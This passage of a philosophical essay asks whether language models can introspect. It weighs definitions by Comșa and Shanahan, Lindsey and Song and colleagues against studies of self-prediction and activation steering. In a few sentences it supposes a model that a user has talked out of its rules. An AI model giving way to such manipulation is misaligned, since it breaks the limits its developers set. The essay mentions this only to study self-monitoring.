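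Kammerer and Frankish exclude a scientist who works out their own mental states from brain scans, because with current technology the scans would not usually yield information for online control. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that a definition meant for all possible minds should not depend on current technology, and that an unusual scientist might act on the scans anyway. The objection seems right. To be consistent, Kammerer and Frankish would have to accept that a fast enough scanner could let people introspect.

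Stoljar also argues that their definition does not pick out a natural subject of study. The definition counts a system as introspecting when it uses its general understanding of minds to interpret itself, but not when it interprets someone else in the same way. The elephant case is open to this objection, since a model could judge another model's sentence just as it judges its own. But the requirement about control gives a reason to treat the two judgments differently. A model that finds its own text erratic can write its next sentence more carefully, but it has no reason to do so when the erratic text is another model's.

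### Notebooks and context windows

A defender of the liberal view can also argue that a causal route through the text stays inside the model. Comșa and Shanahan hint at this in a footnote, where they use "internal" for whatever is hidden from the user and admit that the boundary is blurred even for people. They cite *The extended mind*, in which Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that things outside a person's head can be part of that person's mind. Temperature is already a borderline case of something internal to the model, since the software applies it to scores that the network has finished computing.

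Clark and Chalmers discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often rotate shapes on the screen to see whether they fit. If a brain implant did the same job, people would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

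Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. They argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, since the entry guides his behaviour just as Inga's memory guides hers.

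"The Extended Mind" lists four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically accepts what he finds, and he wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it. The paper leaves open whether the last feature is necessary. One objection is that Otto perceives his notebook whereas Inga introspects. The paper replies that this begs the question, because if Otto and his notebook form a single system, reading an entry only moves information within that system.

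A model's context window has the first two features to a greater degree than any notebook. Otto can do many things without his notes, whereas a language model has to process its context to produce any token. The third feature fits the model's own answers better than the user's messages, since a model usually builds on what it has written but may dispute what a user tells it. Conscious acceptance is harder to attribute to a model, though it is the feature Clark and Chalmers are least sure about.

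A system can use a store of text without that store becoming part of the system. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a system called Digital Andy from a GPT model and a database of 58 works by Clark. When a user asks a question, a separate application finds the most relevant passages and inserts them into the prompt. Smart and colleagues concluded that this did not make Digital Andy an extended cognitive system. The context window is a better candidate for being part of such a system in at least one respect, because the model wrote much of the text in it.

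Even if the context window is part of the model, the argument only partly supports the liberal view. Otto's entry is supposed to be his belief about the museum, so when he reads it he is consulting the belief itself. The sentences about bridges are effects of the steering rather than the model's preoccupation itself, and they would stay in the context if someone switched the steering off. Similarly, a man who infers from his trembling hands that he is afraid relies on a part of himself, but he is still making an inference. The argument works better for a state that consists partly of text, such as a plan that a model has written down and is following. A model that rereads its plan to say what it is doing is in much the same position as Otto.

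### Which causal processes count

Comșa and Shanahan also do not specify what kind of causal process their definition requires, and some kinds should clearly not count. Suppose that a model ignores its sentence about elephants and always scores the verdict LOW 2 points higher than HIGH. If these are the only two candidates, the formula above gives HIGH a probability of about 2% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 21% at 1.5. When HIGH does come up at 1.5, the report is accurate and the high temperature helped to cause it. But the model has not assessed anything. The temperature produced the right word by accident, much as nervousness loosened the climber's grip.

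Comșa and Shanahan begin to answer this by requiring the causal connection to be "relevant". In their example, the model reasons about the feature of the text that the temperature affected. "Relevant" is no more precise than Davidson's "in the right way", but Lewis's and Peacocke's conditions can help, because they concern how the model's verdict varies with the temperature. The biased model answers LOW most of the time at both settings, so its verdicts do not match the temperature across a range of cases. A model that judged its sentences well would answer LOW at low settings and HIGH at high ones.

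With a condition like this, the liberal view can reject accidental links and still accept links through text. It would also reject verdicts that depend on whether the user asked for a factual or a crazy sentence rather than on the temperature. The condition would not distinguish reading one's own text from more direct ways of knowing, just as it did not distinguish remembering from relearning in Kent's case. Comșa and Shanahan need not see this as a defect, since they do not think introspection has to be direct.

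### A notebook that anyone can read

Anyone can read Otto's notebook, just as anyone can read a model's answers, so neither seems to give privileged access. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, replies that a person just happens to have sole access to their memories, and that the memories would still belong to that person if a future technology occasionally let someone else tap into them. For Clark, Otto's relation to the notebook is special because he accepts its entries more or less automatically, as other readers might not.

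A hidden chain of thought is a similar case. The user cannot see it, but the developer could decide to show it. It would be strange if that decision changed whether the model was introspecting.

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, strengthens the objection by giving Otto a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. The brothers share a notebook and trust each other's entries as much as their own. If the notebook contains Otto's beliefs, it contains Ingo's too, and Ingo has the same access to Otto's beliefs as Otto does. Someone might answer that Otto can learn what he believes just by reading the notebook, whereas Ingo must also know that Otto relies on it. Gertler then imagines that someone swaps the notebook for an hour with a copy that has the museum's address on 51st Street. An hour is too short for the copy's contents to become Otto's beliefs, so if he consults it to find out what he believes,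 he will be wrong. Otto was therefore also assuming that the notebook was the one he relies on, which is the same assumption Ingo makes to learn what Otto believes.

Language models can easily be in the twins' position, because one model can take over another's conversation. To reduce this problem, Comșa and Shanahan asked for the sentence and the verdict in a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. This helps in practice, but software could in principle switch models between any two tokens.

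Gertler concludes that only occurrent states, such as the thoughts and sensations a person is having now, strictly belong to the mind. This protects privileged access, but it excludes both Inga's stored memory of the address and Otto's notebook. Comșa and Shanahan do not need such a drastic solution, because their definition of introspection does not require privileged access. They can accept that another reader could reach the same verdict from the same sentence and still call the model's verdict introspective.

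## The view that the route must stay inside the model

Critics of Comșa and Shanahan's definition think it gives up what makes introspection valuable. On their stricter view, a model that infers its state from its own words is in the same position as any other reader of them, and its report is a guess about itself, even if it is a good one. The critics disagree about what to require instead.

### Lindsey's four criteria

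Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of its own state meets four criteria. The description must be accurate, which excludes a model that claims knowledge it lacks or misdescribes how it did a sum. It must be grounded, which excludes the model that calls itself a transformer only because of its training. The third criterion, internality, requires that the state's influence on the description not pass through the model's sampled outputs. This excludes the model that finds bridges in its answers and a model that concludes from its own strange replies that a user has tricked it into ignoring its rules. Finally, the model must have a metacognitive representation of the state. It must represent the fact about itself before or while it writes the report, so that the fact does not first appear in the report.

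Lindsey states the internality criterion in two ways that are not equivalent. The first requires the influence to take a path inside the model. The second disqualifies any description that could be inferred from the model's earlier outputs. Suppose a steered model registers its preoccupation internally but has also written three sentences about bridges. Its report may have come by the internal path, but it fails the second version because nobody can tell whether it did. The second version makes sense as a rule of evidence, since Lindsey offers the criteria as tests of whether a response demonstrates introspective awareness and accepts that a model could introspect without demonstrating it.

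A route can stay inside the model and still be direct translation. In the "love" example, the push acts on the word choice within a single forward pass, so the path is internal and no earlier output carries the influence. Davidson's climber is similar, because the whole chain from his wish to his loosened grip is inside his body but is still deviant.

This is why Lindsey adds the fourth criterion, and tests for it indirectly by asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thoughts. Pushing the model towards "love" does not by itself make it more likely to reply "yes", so the model has to do something further with the state to answer correctly. Lindsey regards this as only suggestive, and none of the experiments identifies a metacognitive representation directly.

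Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe a mechanism that would pass such a test without any self-monitoring. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations exceeds a threshold could detect interventions reliably and by a direct internal path. But it would work as an alarm, without any thought about the model's own state. They compare what is missing to reflection in some programming languages, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, in addition to using the values themselves.

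Lindsey allows that the recognition may cover only one property of a thought, such as whether it is out of place. This fits a later result in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), where models could often detect that something was wrong without being able to name the injected concept. It remains unclear how much such recognition involves beyond detecting that something is wrong. Singh and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot settle this, and that researchers will eventually need evidence about the model's internal organisation.

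### Doing better than an outsider

Song and colleagues require privileged access instead: the model must learn about its state more reliably than an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could, using no more computation than the model uses. The model's process need not be perfectly reliable. Only the amount of computation counts, so slower hardware does not put the outsider at a disadvantage. They are also willing to exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron, even if a model had a shortcut to them.

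Proponents of this view need the limit on computation because nothing in a language model is strictly private. Researchers with access to the model can record every activation, but working out what the activations mean may take a great deal of computation. If a model could report its internal states with little computation, people would gain something from asking it. If it only judges its own text, they could give the text to another evaluator instead. Hiding the text would change little, since an outsider could prompt the model for a similar sentence and judge that.

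Lindsey finds this definition more compelling than Comșa and Shanahan's and describes privileged access as related to internality. But a model can meet either condition without the other, because internality concerns whether the causal path stays inside the model, while privileged access concerns whether the model reports on itself more accurately than an outsider can.

An experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues re-examined, shows how an internal path might bring no advantage. In the original experiment, models received short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby that one loves or hates her, with labels computed from the model's own activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the models could predict the labels of new sentences. The labels also followed the meaning of the sentences, so this success was not clear evidence that the models knew their own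 activations. Singh and colleagues broke this connection by shuffling the original ethical labels before training the classifier that read the activations. The new labels still described something in the activations, but the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

In another version, simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the model's layers had processed it, did at least as well as the models. The same happened in an experiment on conflicting beliefs, in which a model that knows Paris is the capital of France reads that the capital is Rome. Cases were sorted into three groups by the relative strength of the two beliefs inside the model, and the task was to predict the group. On one measure, Gemma 3 27B was right about itself 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the equivalents of "France" and "Rome" was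 right 57% of the time. The models may have consulted their activations in these experiments, but an outsider could have learned as much from the input alone.

The opposite case is a model that reads its own text better than anyone else can. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests called Introspect-Bench, which includes a game where a model writes ten clues to a secret word and a fresh copy of the model has to guess it. The copy might do better than other models because it has learned the same associations as the writer, even though everything it knows about the word comes through the text. Nearly all the models scored above 90%, so the game did little to distinguish them.

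Direct translation can satisfy both conditions. An outsider would need to examine the model's activations to know that it was about to say "love", whereas the model needs only to finish its sentence. Singh and colleagues therefore consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient. They point out that everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model judging whether a film review is favourable draws on its representation of the review's tone, but nobody would call this introspection.

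### A report that could be about someone else

A third defense of the strict view starts from a peculiarity of self-knowledge. Someone who feels hungry in the usual way may be mistaking anxiety for hunger, but cannot sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is somebody else. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Sydney Shoemaker, whose work made the idea prominent, gave "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" as an example of a question that makes no sense in such a case.

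Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that a model judging its temperature from a sentence lacks this immunity. The sentence is public, and the model could apply the same reasoning to a sentence by a user or another model. The model can therefore be right that the writer had a high temperature but wrong in thinking that it was the writer itself. Zakharova compares the model to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and later infers from the muddled style that they must have been anxious. The inference may be correct, and the anxiety may have caused the muddle, but the person could have drawn the same inference about a stranger from a paragraph the stranger wrote.

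Philosophers disagree about what gives human self-knowledge its immunity. Shoemaker thought that being in a mental state directly produces the belief that one is in it, without one having to work out whose state it is. Gareth Evans attributed the immunity mainly to the kind of information involved. A person's sense of limb position normally provides information only about their own body, so someone who feels an arm moving does not first have to work out whose arm it is.

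Evans also discussed a deviant causal chain in which someone has an apparent memory that comes from another person's past. They might take themselves to have done what the other person did. Shoemaker thought the possibility of such cases shows that ordinary memory involves an identification, and so is not immune to error through misidentification. Evans replied that the person is not really remembering, because the information comes from the wrong source.

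The dispute matters for language models because activations can come from the wrong source too. In experiments described below, researchers took activation patterns from one model and fed them into another, which learned to describe them. A model that took such a pattern for its own would be wrong about whose state it was, even though it had read no text. Evans could again reply that the model would not be introspecting, because its information did not come through the normal channel. That channel carries information about the model itself unless someone interferes, whereas a context window routinely holds other people's words. The formatting of a conversation usually marks which words are the model's, but a prefill puts someone else's words under the same mark, so a model that relies on the mark can misidentify the author.

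One of Zakharova's two further arguments is that introspection takes time and needs a subject that persists through it, whereas a language model has only a record of the conversation that it rereads at each step. Successive replies may even come from copies of the model in different data centres. If this argument works, it also rules out introspection by an internal route that extends over several steps, so it does not favour the strict view over the liberal one. Zakharova concedes that some people will think a subject lasting for a single forward pass could introspect.

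The other argument is that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection. A heating system may track the temperature of every room, adjust itself and send reports to the owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that the states of a heating system are not mental. Zakharova replies that they do not require a system to represent its states as mental, so the mechanism could be the same whether or not the states are mental. Even Kammerer and Frankish deny that a scientist who applies a theory to data about their own behaviour is introspecting, and a model does something close to this when it judges its own sentence.

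### The temperature studies

Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output. Song and colleagues ran such a test in June 2025 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first checked what the models' verdicts depended on. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures between 0 and 2, giving 567 responses per model.

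Whether the prompt asked for a crazy or a factual sentence determined nearly every verdict, regardless of temperature. The subject had a smaller effect, but three of the four models answered HIGH more often about the imaginary creatures than about elephants.

For the second study, they kept the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They showed each sentence to all four models, along with the kind of sentence the prompt had asked for, and had them judge the writer's temperature. This let them compare a model's judgment of itself straight after writing, its judgment of its own sentence presented as some model's work, and its judgment of another model's sentence. Accuracy was no better than chance in any of the three cases, and the model that wrote a sentence judged it no more accurately than the others did.

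The comparison was slightly unfair to the writers. They judged their sentences at the same temperature they had used to write them, so at high settings their reasoning was more random too, while the separate judges all ran at a temperature of 0. But even models running at 0 were no better at judging their own sentences than other models' sentences, so the difference in temperature cannot explain the whole result.

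### Models that predict themselves and each other

Most other tests of privileged access ask models to predict behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model on examples of how it responded to prompts, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then had to predict, without a chain of thought, how the first model would respond to new kinds of prompt, such as the second letter of its answer or whether it would choose the option that made more money. If the models knew only what the examples had taught them, the first model should have had no consistent advantage.

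Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage each model had in predicting itself. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on a thousand responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. Without any new training in self-prediction, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

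They suspect that the models simulate themselves. For example, a model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" internally and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the main character of a story, which they could hardly work out in one forward pass. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling, because it gives the model facts about what it would do, not about its current state. Singh and colleagues add that a model can simulate itself without representing any of its own states, since it only has to begin doing what it would have done anyway.

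Self-prediction also fits Song and colleagues' definition awkwardly. An outsider who can prompt the model can find out how it would respond by simply running the prompt, with little or no extra computation. Binder and colleagues admit that their tasks have no practical use for this reason. Comparisons between models therefore test the weaker claim that a model does better than an outsider who has only examples or a transcript.

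Naphade and colleagues found that models had an advantage in answering questions about themselves, even without special training. Besides the guessing game, Introspect-Bench has models predict a particular word of their own answer, identify which of several similar questions led to a given response, and predict how they will decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Across the tests, models did significantly better on questions about themselves than other models did on the same questions (*p* = 0.021). In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were, so it had not simply reported its first reaction.

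*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar pattern in explanations. A model's own explanation of its answer helped predict that model's behaviour in other cases more than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Part of the advantage may come from hidden reasoning that only the model itself had access to, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write hidden reasoning.

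In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what patterns of activation stand for, given the patterns directly as input, and to predict what would happen if a researcher replaced an activation or removed a hint from a question. Qwen3-8B learned to predict the effects of changes to Qwen3-8B much better than Llama-3.1-8B did.

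In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a different result with closely matched models. They used an automated investigator to find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and test what caused it. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether such a change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Both models were trained on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen and, in a separate run, on the same number about Llama. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new cases per target, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

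| Study | What the models had to predict or describe | Result on itself | Result of another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Features of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Features of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama 70B would give way to pressure from the user | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
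| Li and colleagues | How removing a hint would affect Qwen3-8B's answer | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Li and colleagues | What activation patterns in Llama-3.1-8B stand for (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 77.0 (Llama-3-8B), 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether changing the prompt would change the behaviour | No advantage | As good as the model itself |

### Why the results differ

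Much depends on how similar the outsider is to the model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model is always most similar to itself, so it may predict itself best simply because it would respond in the same way. To separate likeness from self-access, they tested 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. For two sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ that differed in a single point of grammar, they measured which one a model found more probable:

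Δ*Direct* = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one answer, which they called Δ*Meta*. If a model has access to its own knowledge of grammar, its Δ*Meta* should follow its own Δ*Direct* more closely than it follows the Δ*Direct* of a very similar model. The correlations rose with the similarity between two models, but comparing a model with itself produced no further rise. A second experiment, on choosing the more likely next word, gave the same result.

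Some of the positive results could come from similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained. Introspect-Bench has no near-identical models for comparison, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* deliberately took the rival explanations from other model families. Li and colleagues included closely related models, and found that Llama-3-8B described the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did itself. They also found that the more similar two models' activations were, the better one could explain the other. A model's advantage over unrelated models may still be useful, but if a closely related model has the same advantage, it does not come from access that only the model itself has.

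The task matters too. A model may be able to simulate a one-word answer within a forward pass, but is unlikely to manage a page of text. Temperature is an especially unfavourable case because a model can infer it only from text. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the outsider could learn a great deal from the transcript. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target, did about as well as the trained models from the transcript alone. If a transcript reveals most of what anyone can predict, private information can add little.

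None of this fully explains why Karvonen and colleagues disagree with Li and colleagues, who found a large advantage on a narrower version of the task. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had also found no advantage in predicting the influence of hints. Alternatively, a model may have to learn its general habits from the examples before it can use any private information, which would take longer when the behaviour is more varied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

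Even a clear result would not show which route a model used. Two of the four Introspect-Bench tasks give a model text that it wrote itself, so it could succeed by reading that text. And when Llama predicts Qwen as well as Qwen predicts itself, Qwen may still be using an internal path that carries no more information than the transcript.

### Whether a useful monitor has to be private

Lindsey grants that inferring one's state from one's outputs is "important and useful in practice". A model that infers from its odd replies that a user has talked it out of its rules can stop breaking them. This is valuable even if a human moderator could have noticed too, just as Zakharova's heating system keeps a house warm even though anyone can read its thermostats. Song and colleagues object that such a model does only what an external evaluator could do. But an evaluator has to be present and read the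 conversation in time, whereas the model is already processing the text.

A defender of the strict view can accept all this and still refuse to call it introspection. The refusal matters in practice when people want a report to reveal something that the text does not show. If a model has been steered toward a bridge but has not yet mentioned one, rereading its answers will not reveal the steering, and its assurance that nothing is wrong will be no more reliable than that of an outsider who read the same answers.

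## Whether reliable self-inference is deviant at all

Defenders and critics of self-inference agree about how it works but disagree about whether a causal path through the model's own text disqualifies a report as self-knowledge, the way the climber's nerves disqualify his slack grip as an action. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on recent experiments, comes close to raising this question. It says that Comșa and Shanahan's definition is plausible only if they spell out the causal process, because "deviant causal processes that shouldn't count are easy to dream up". It also suggests that Lindsey's criteria and Song and colleagues' definition may let in mechanisms that nobody would want to count. The essay gives no method for recognising a deviant process, but philosophers have devised several for action, perception and memory.

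### Five tests and five routes

Those tests give the following results for the five routes by which a model can arrive at a true self-report. A pass means the test gives no reason to call the route deviant.

| How the report arises | Counterfactual dependence | Differential explanation | No second agent | Stored trace | Exercise of a competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact learned in training | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
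| Direct translation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Not needed | Fails |
| Self-inference from earlier answers | Passes while the text follows the state | Passes, if only coarsely | Passes, unless someone else shapes or interprets the text | Fails | Passes if the model judges the evidence well |
| Reading one's own chain of thought | Passes while the working follows the state | Passes, if only coarsely | Passes | Passes only if the working was part of the process | Passes if the model judges the evidence well |
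| Stored-state retrieval | Passes | Passes for position, often fails for content | Passes | Passes | Unclear |

Researchers have already applied the test of counterfactual dependence to language models. The test is close to Lindsey's grounding criterion, and Tang and colleagues ran it by overwriting a neuron's value and checking whether the report changed accordingly. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett credit Betley and colleagues with noticing earlier that training might separately produce a habit and a true description of it. That would resemble Lewis's example of a computer that lights up a screen to match a man's hallucinations.

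Applying the other four tests appears to be new, although some published results bear on them. Differential explanation requires the report to vary with the state over a range of values. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined models' numerical ratings of their own states. Steering a model along directions associated with emotions changed the ratings as expected, so the ratings depended on something inside the model. But they were not specific to the state the question named, and larger models did no better. Lederman and Mahowald's models had a similar weakness. They could often detect an injected concept without naming it, so many different concepts would have led to the same report.

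The ban on second agents excludes some reports that look harmless. For example, a model calls itself a transformer because its developers knew what they had built and trained it to say so. If they had built another kind of network, they would presumably have trained it to say something else. The causal chain from the architecture to the report therefore runs through the developers' intentions, much as the chain from Kent's accident to his later story runs through Gray. The steered Claude that reported its preoccupation only after a user pointed it out may be in the same position. Researchers who steer a model do not make its report deviant in this way, because they act before the state exists, just as someone who frightens a friend does not stop the friend from knowing that they are afraid.

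A trace is needed only when the reported state is past. In direct translation, the push towards "love" is still acting when the model produces the word, so nothing has to preserve it. Stored-state retrieval uses something like a trace, because activations from earlier tokens help to produce the report. A model's earlier sentences also preserve something of its state, but the model has to read them, so they are more like Kent's diary than his memory.

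Direct translation fails only the test of competence. The same push would make the model say "love" when giving a tennis score, so the true sentence "I am thinking about love" shows no skill at self-description. Self-inference does better on this test. A model that can distinguish erratic prose from plain prose, and infer the temperature from the difference, gets the answer right because it is good at the task. Training can improve such skills. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which two models reported how heavily they had weighted various attributes in making choices. The reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. After training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 on subjects outside the training. This suggests that the skill is general, but doesn't show which route the models use.

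### A dependence that comes and goes

Several verdicts on self-inference are conditional, and an example with invented numbers shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose a model writes a sentence and then reports whether its own sampling temperature is high or low.

| Prompt (invented figures) | Reports "high" when the temperature is high | Reports "high" when the temperature is low | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
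| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Asks for wild prose | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

The model's report depends strongly on the temperature when prompts are neutral, but hardly at all when they ask for wild prose. At a high temperature, the model is right 80% of the time with neutral prompts and 90% with wild ones, so someone who tested it only at a high temperature would think that it did better with wild prompts. But if high and low temperatures are equally common, its overall accuracy is 80% with neutral prompts and only 52.5% with wild ones, which is little better than guessing.

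One can also ask how many of the true reports of a high temperature owe their truth to the temperature. Let *h* be the rate of "high" reports at a high temperature and *l* the rate at a low one. If raising the temperature never turns a report of "high" into a report of "low", then the share of true "high" reports that the model would not have made at a low temperature is:

(*h* − *l*) / *h*

For neutral prompts this is 60/80, or 75%, and for wild prompts it is 5/90, or about 6%. In the remaining 94% of wild-prompt cases, the model would have given the same report at a low temperature and been wrong. Those reports are true by coincidence, much as a hallucination of a wizard is accurate when a wizard happens to be there.

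Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, offers a way to describe the difference between the two settings. A causal claim is sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would not hold if they were somewhat different. If Suzy breaks a bottle by throwing a rock at it, the claim that her throw broke the bottle is fairly insensitive, because the bottle would also have broken if she had thrown a little later or in a light wind. Now suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, Billy throws, and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratching, but only because of Billy's promise. Woodward argues only that people tend to find sensitive causes defective or unusual, not that they aren't causes.

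In the invented example, the link between temperature and report holds only if nobody asks for a particular style. How serious this is depends on which changes of circumstance matter. Woodward thinks that far-fetched changes count for little. Nobody calls Suzy's throw a sensitive cause of the bottle's breaking just because a steel barrier would have stopped the rock. Adding something to the situation also tends to count for less than removing something already there. A defender of self-inference could treat the request for wild prose as an added obstacle, like the barrier, but such barriers are rare, whereas people often ask language models for imaginative writing. A better comparison is Woodward's example of a gene that produces a certain trait only if the organism develops at between 15 and 18°C. If other temperatures are common where the organism lives, people will naturally regard the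 link between gene and trait as sensitive.

A causal claim involves two conditionals: the effect would follow if the cause were present, and it would not follow if the cause were absent. Woodward gives more weight to the first, which also complicates his account. For the claim that a high temperature causes reports of "high", the first conditional holds up well, at 80% and 90%, and only the second breaks down. People might therefore find nothing odd about the claim. The weakness shows at low temperatures, where the model reports "low" 80% of the time with neutral prompts but only 15% of the time with wild ones. Anyone relying on the reports needs both conditionals to hold, because a report of "high" is uninformative if the model gives it whatever the temperature.

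Song and colleagues make a related point. They allow that temperature reports may have some "causal sensitivity" to the internal state, but say that it is not robust enough to give reliable results. By "sensitivity" they mean dependence, whereas Woodward means fragility.

A link's sensitivity does not depend on whether it runs through text. A bullet through the heart kills by many physiological steps, but it kills in nearly all circumstances, and Woodward concludes that a long causal chain can be quite insensitive. A path inside the model can be very sensitive. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, an injection made a "yes" much more likely only when the prompt included a document about access to earlier states.

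A deviant chain can also be insensitive. Gray might be such a devoted friend that he would have told Kent about the accident in almost any circumstances, but Kent would still not remember it. Sensitivity therefore affects how much to trust a report, but it does not determine whether the report's causal chain is deviant.

### Why it may not be deviant

Suppose, then, that a model infers its state reliably over a wide range of ordinary prompts. Peacocke's condition gives no reason to exclude it. If the state *S* fixes the relevant features of the text by a function *f*, and those features fix the report *R* by a function *g*, then the state fixes the report:

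*R* = *g*(*f*(*S*))

Peacocke's function does not require every step to lie inside the system. Because sampling is partly random, the functions would have to fix probabilities rather than single outcomes, but this is true of nearly anything a model reports in words. Text even has an advantage over some internal states, because a sentence that a model has already written stays the same when someone asks about it. *Don't Ask* found that the rating question disturbed the internal states it was about, and found no strong evidence that the models looked back to the state before the question.

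The path is also regular. A language model uses its earlier tokens whenever it produces a new one, so self-inference does not rely on a freak event like the stampede of pigs. It also does not have to work in all circumstances. Lewis imagines a man who must do business with Martians but cannot stand the sight of them, so he is hypnotized to see a nice black cat wherever there is a Martian. He still sees perfectly well when no Martians are present. Similarly, a model that misjudges its temperature after a request for wild prose might still know it after a neutral prompt.

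The hypnotised man may be unable to tell when his experience is misleading him. The model is better placed to tell, because the request for wild prose is in its context. A competent judge would take the request into account and say that the sentence is a poor guide. The models Song and colleagues tested did not do this. Barry argues that people in deviant cases lack the control that intentional action requires. A model that adjusted its verdict to the quality of the evidence would have something like that control.

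Another argument is that if a camera and electrodes can give a blind person sight, an unusual path could presumably also give a model self-knowledge. Sensory substitution devices, which convert visual information into touch or sound, make this comparison less decisive. According to *On the Capacity for Vision through Sensory Substitution* (2021), experienced users can tell objects apart and will jerk back from a looming surface. But philosophers still disagree about whether these people see, perceive by touch or hearing, or have a new sense. In the case closest to self-inference, someone's visual experience never matches the scene but is wrong so systematically that the person can work out what is there. Lewis himself was undecided about whether this person sees.

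*Introspection in LLMs*, a conceptual essay, adds a practical reason for tolerance. A transformer can do only a limited amount of work in a single forward pass, whereas people face no such limit when they reflect on themselves. Requiring introspection to happen without any output would therefore exclude many processes that seem legitimate. Once a model has written something, it is hard to distinguish direct knowledge from inference, but the essay treats this as a shortcoming of current measurements rather than a reason to narrow the concept.

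### Why it may be deviant

The main argument on the other side is that Kent does not remember his accident, however reliably Gray preserved the story. A function like Peacocke's can hold when information passes through Gray as easily as when it passes through text.

Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, discuss another of Martin and Deutscher's examples, in which the causal chain stays inside the person's body. A student who cannot remember chemical formulas burns them into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the examination. He writes the correct answers, but he remembers only what he inscribed on his palm, not what he read in the book. A hidden chain of thought is similar in that reading text does not become remembering just because the text stays within the system.

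The student can report only what he wrote on his palm, whereas people who remember an experience can often search for more details and wait for them to return. They can still do this when someone else helps. Sutton and Windhorst describe an older couple trying to name a show they had seen on their honeymoon some fifty years before. One recalled that John Hanson was in it, and the other then came up with the title, *Desert Song*. The clue prompted the second partner's memory, since it did not contain the title.

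The same distinction applies to models. If a model's earlier words serve as a prompt, its report may contain more than a reader could get from them, because the model also draws on something else. In pure self-inference, the report never goes beyond what the words support, and the model is in the student's position.

Some philosophers question the verdict on Kent. In *Remembering and relearning*, Álvarez argues that it rests on intuition and that several current theories of memory do not imply it. On Michaelian's theory, for example, some of the material for a memory can come from testimony, and it is hard to say how much would be too much. But Álvarez points out that causal theorists who gave up the verdict would blur the distinction between appropriate and deviant causes. Comșa and Shanahan, who define introspection by a causal link, would face the same difficulty.

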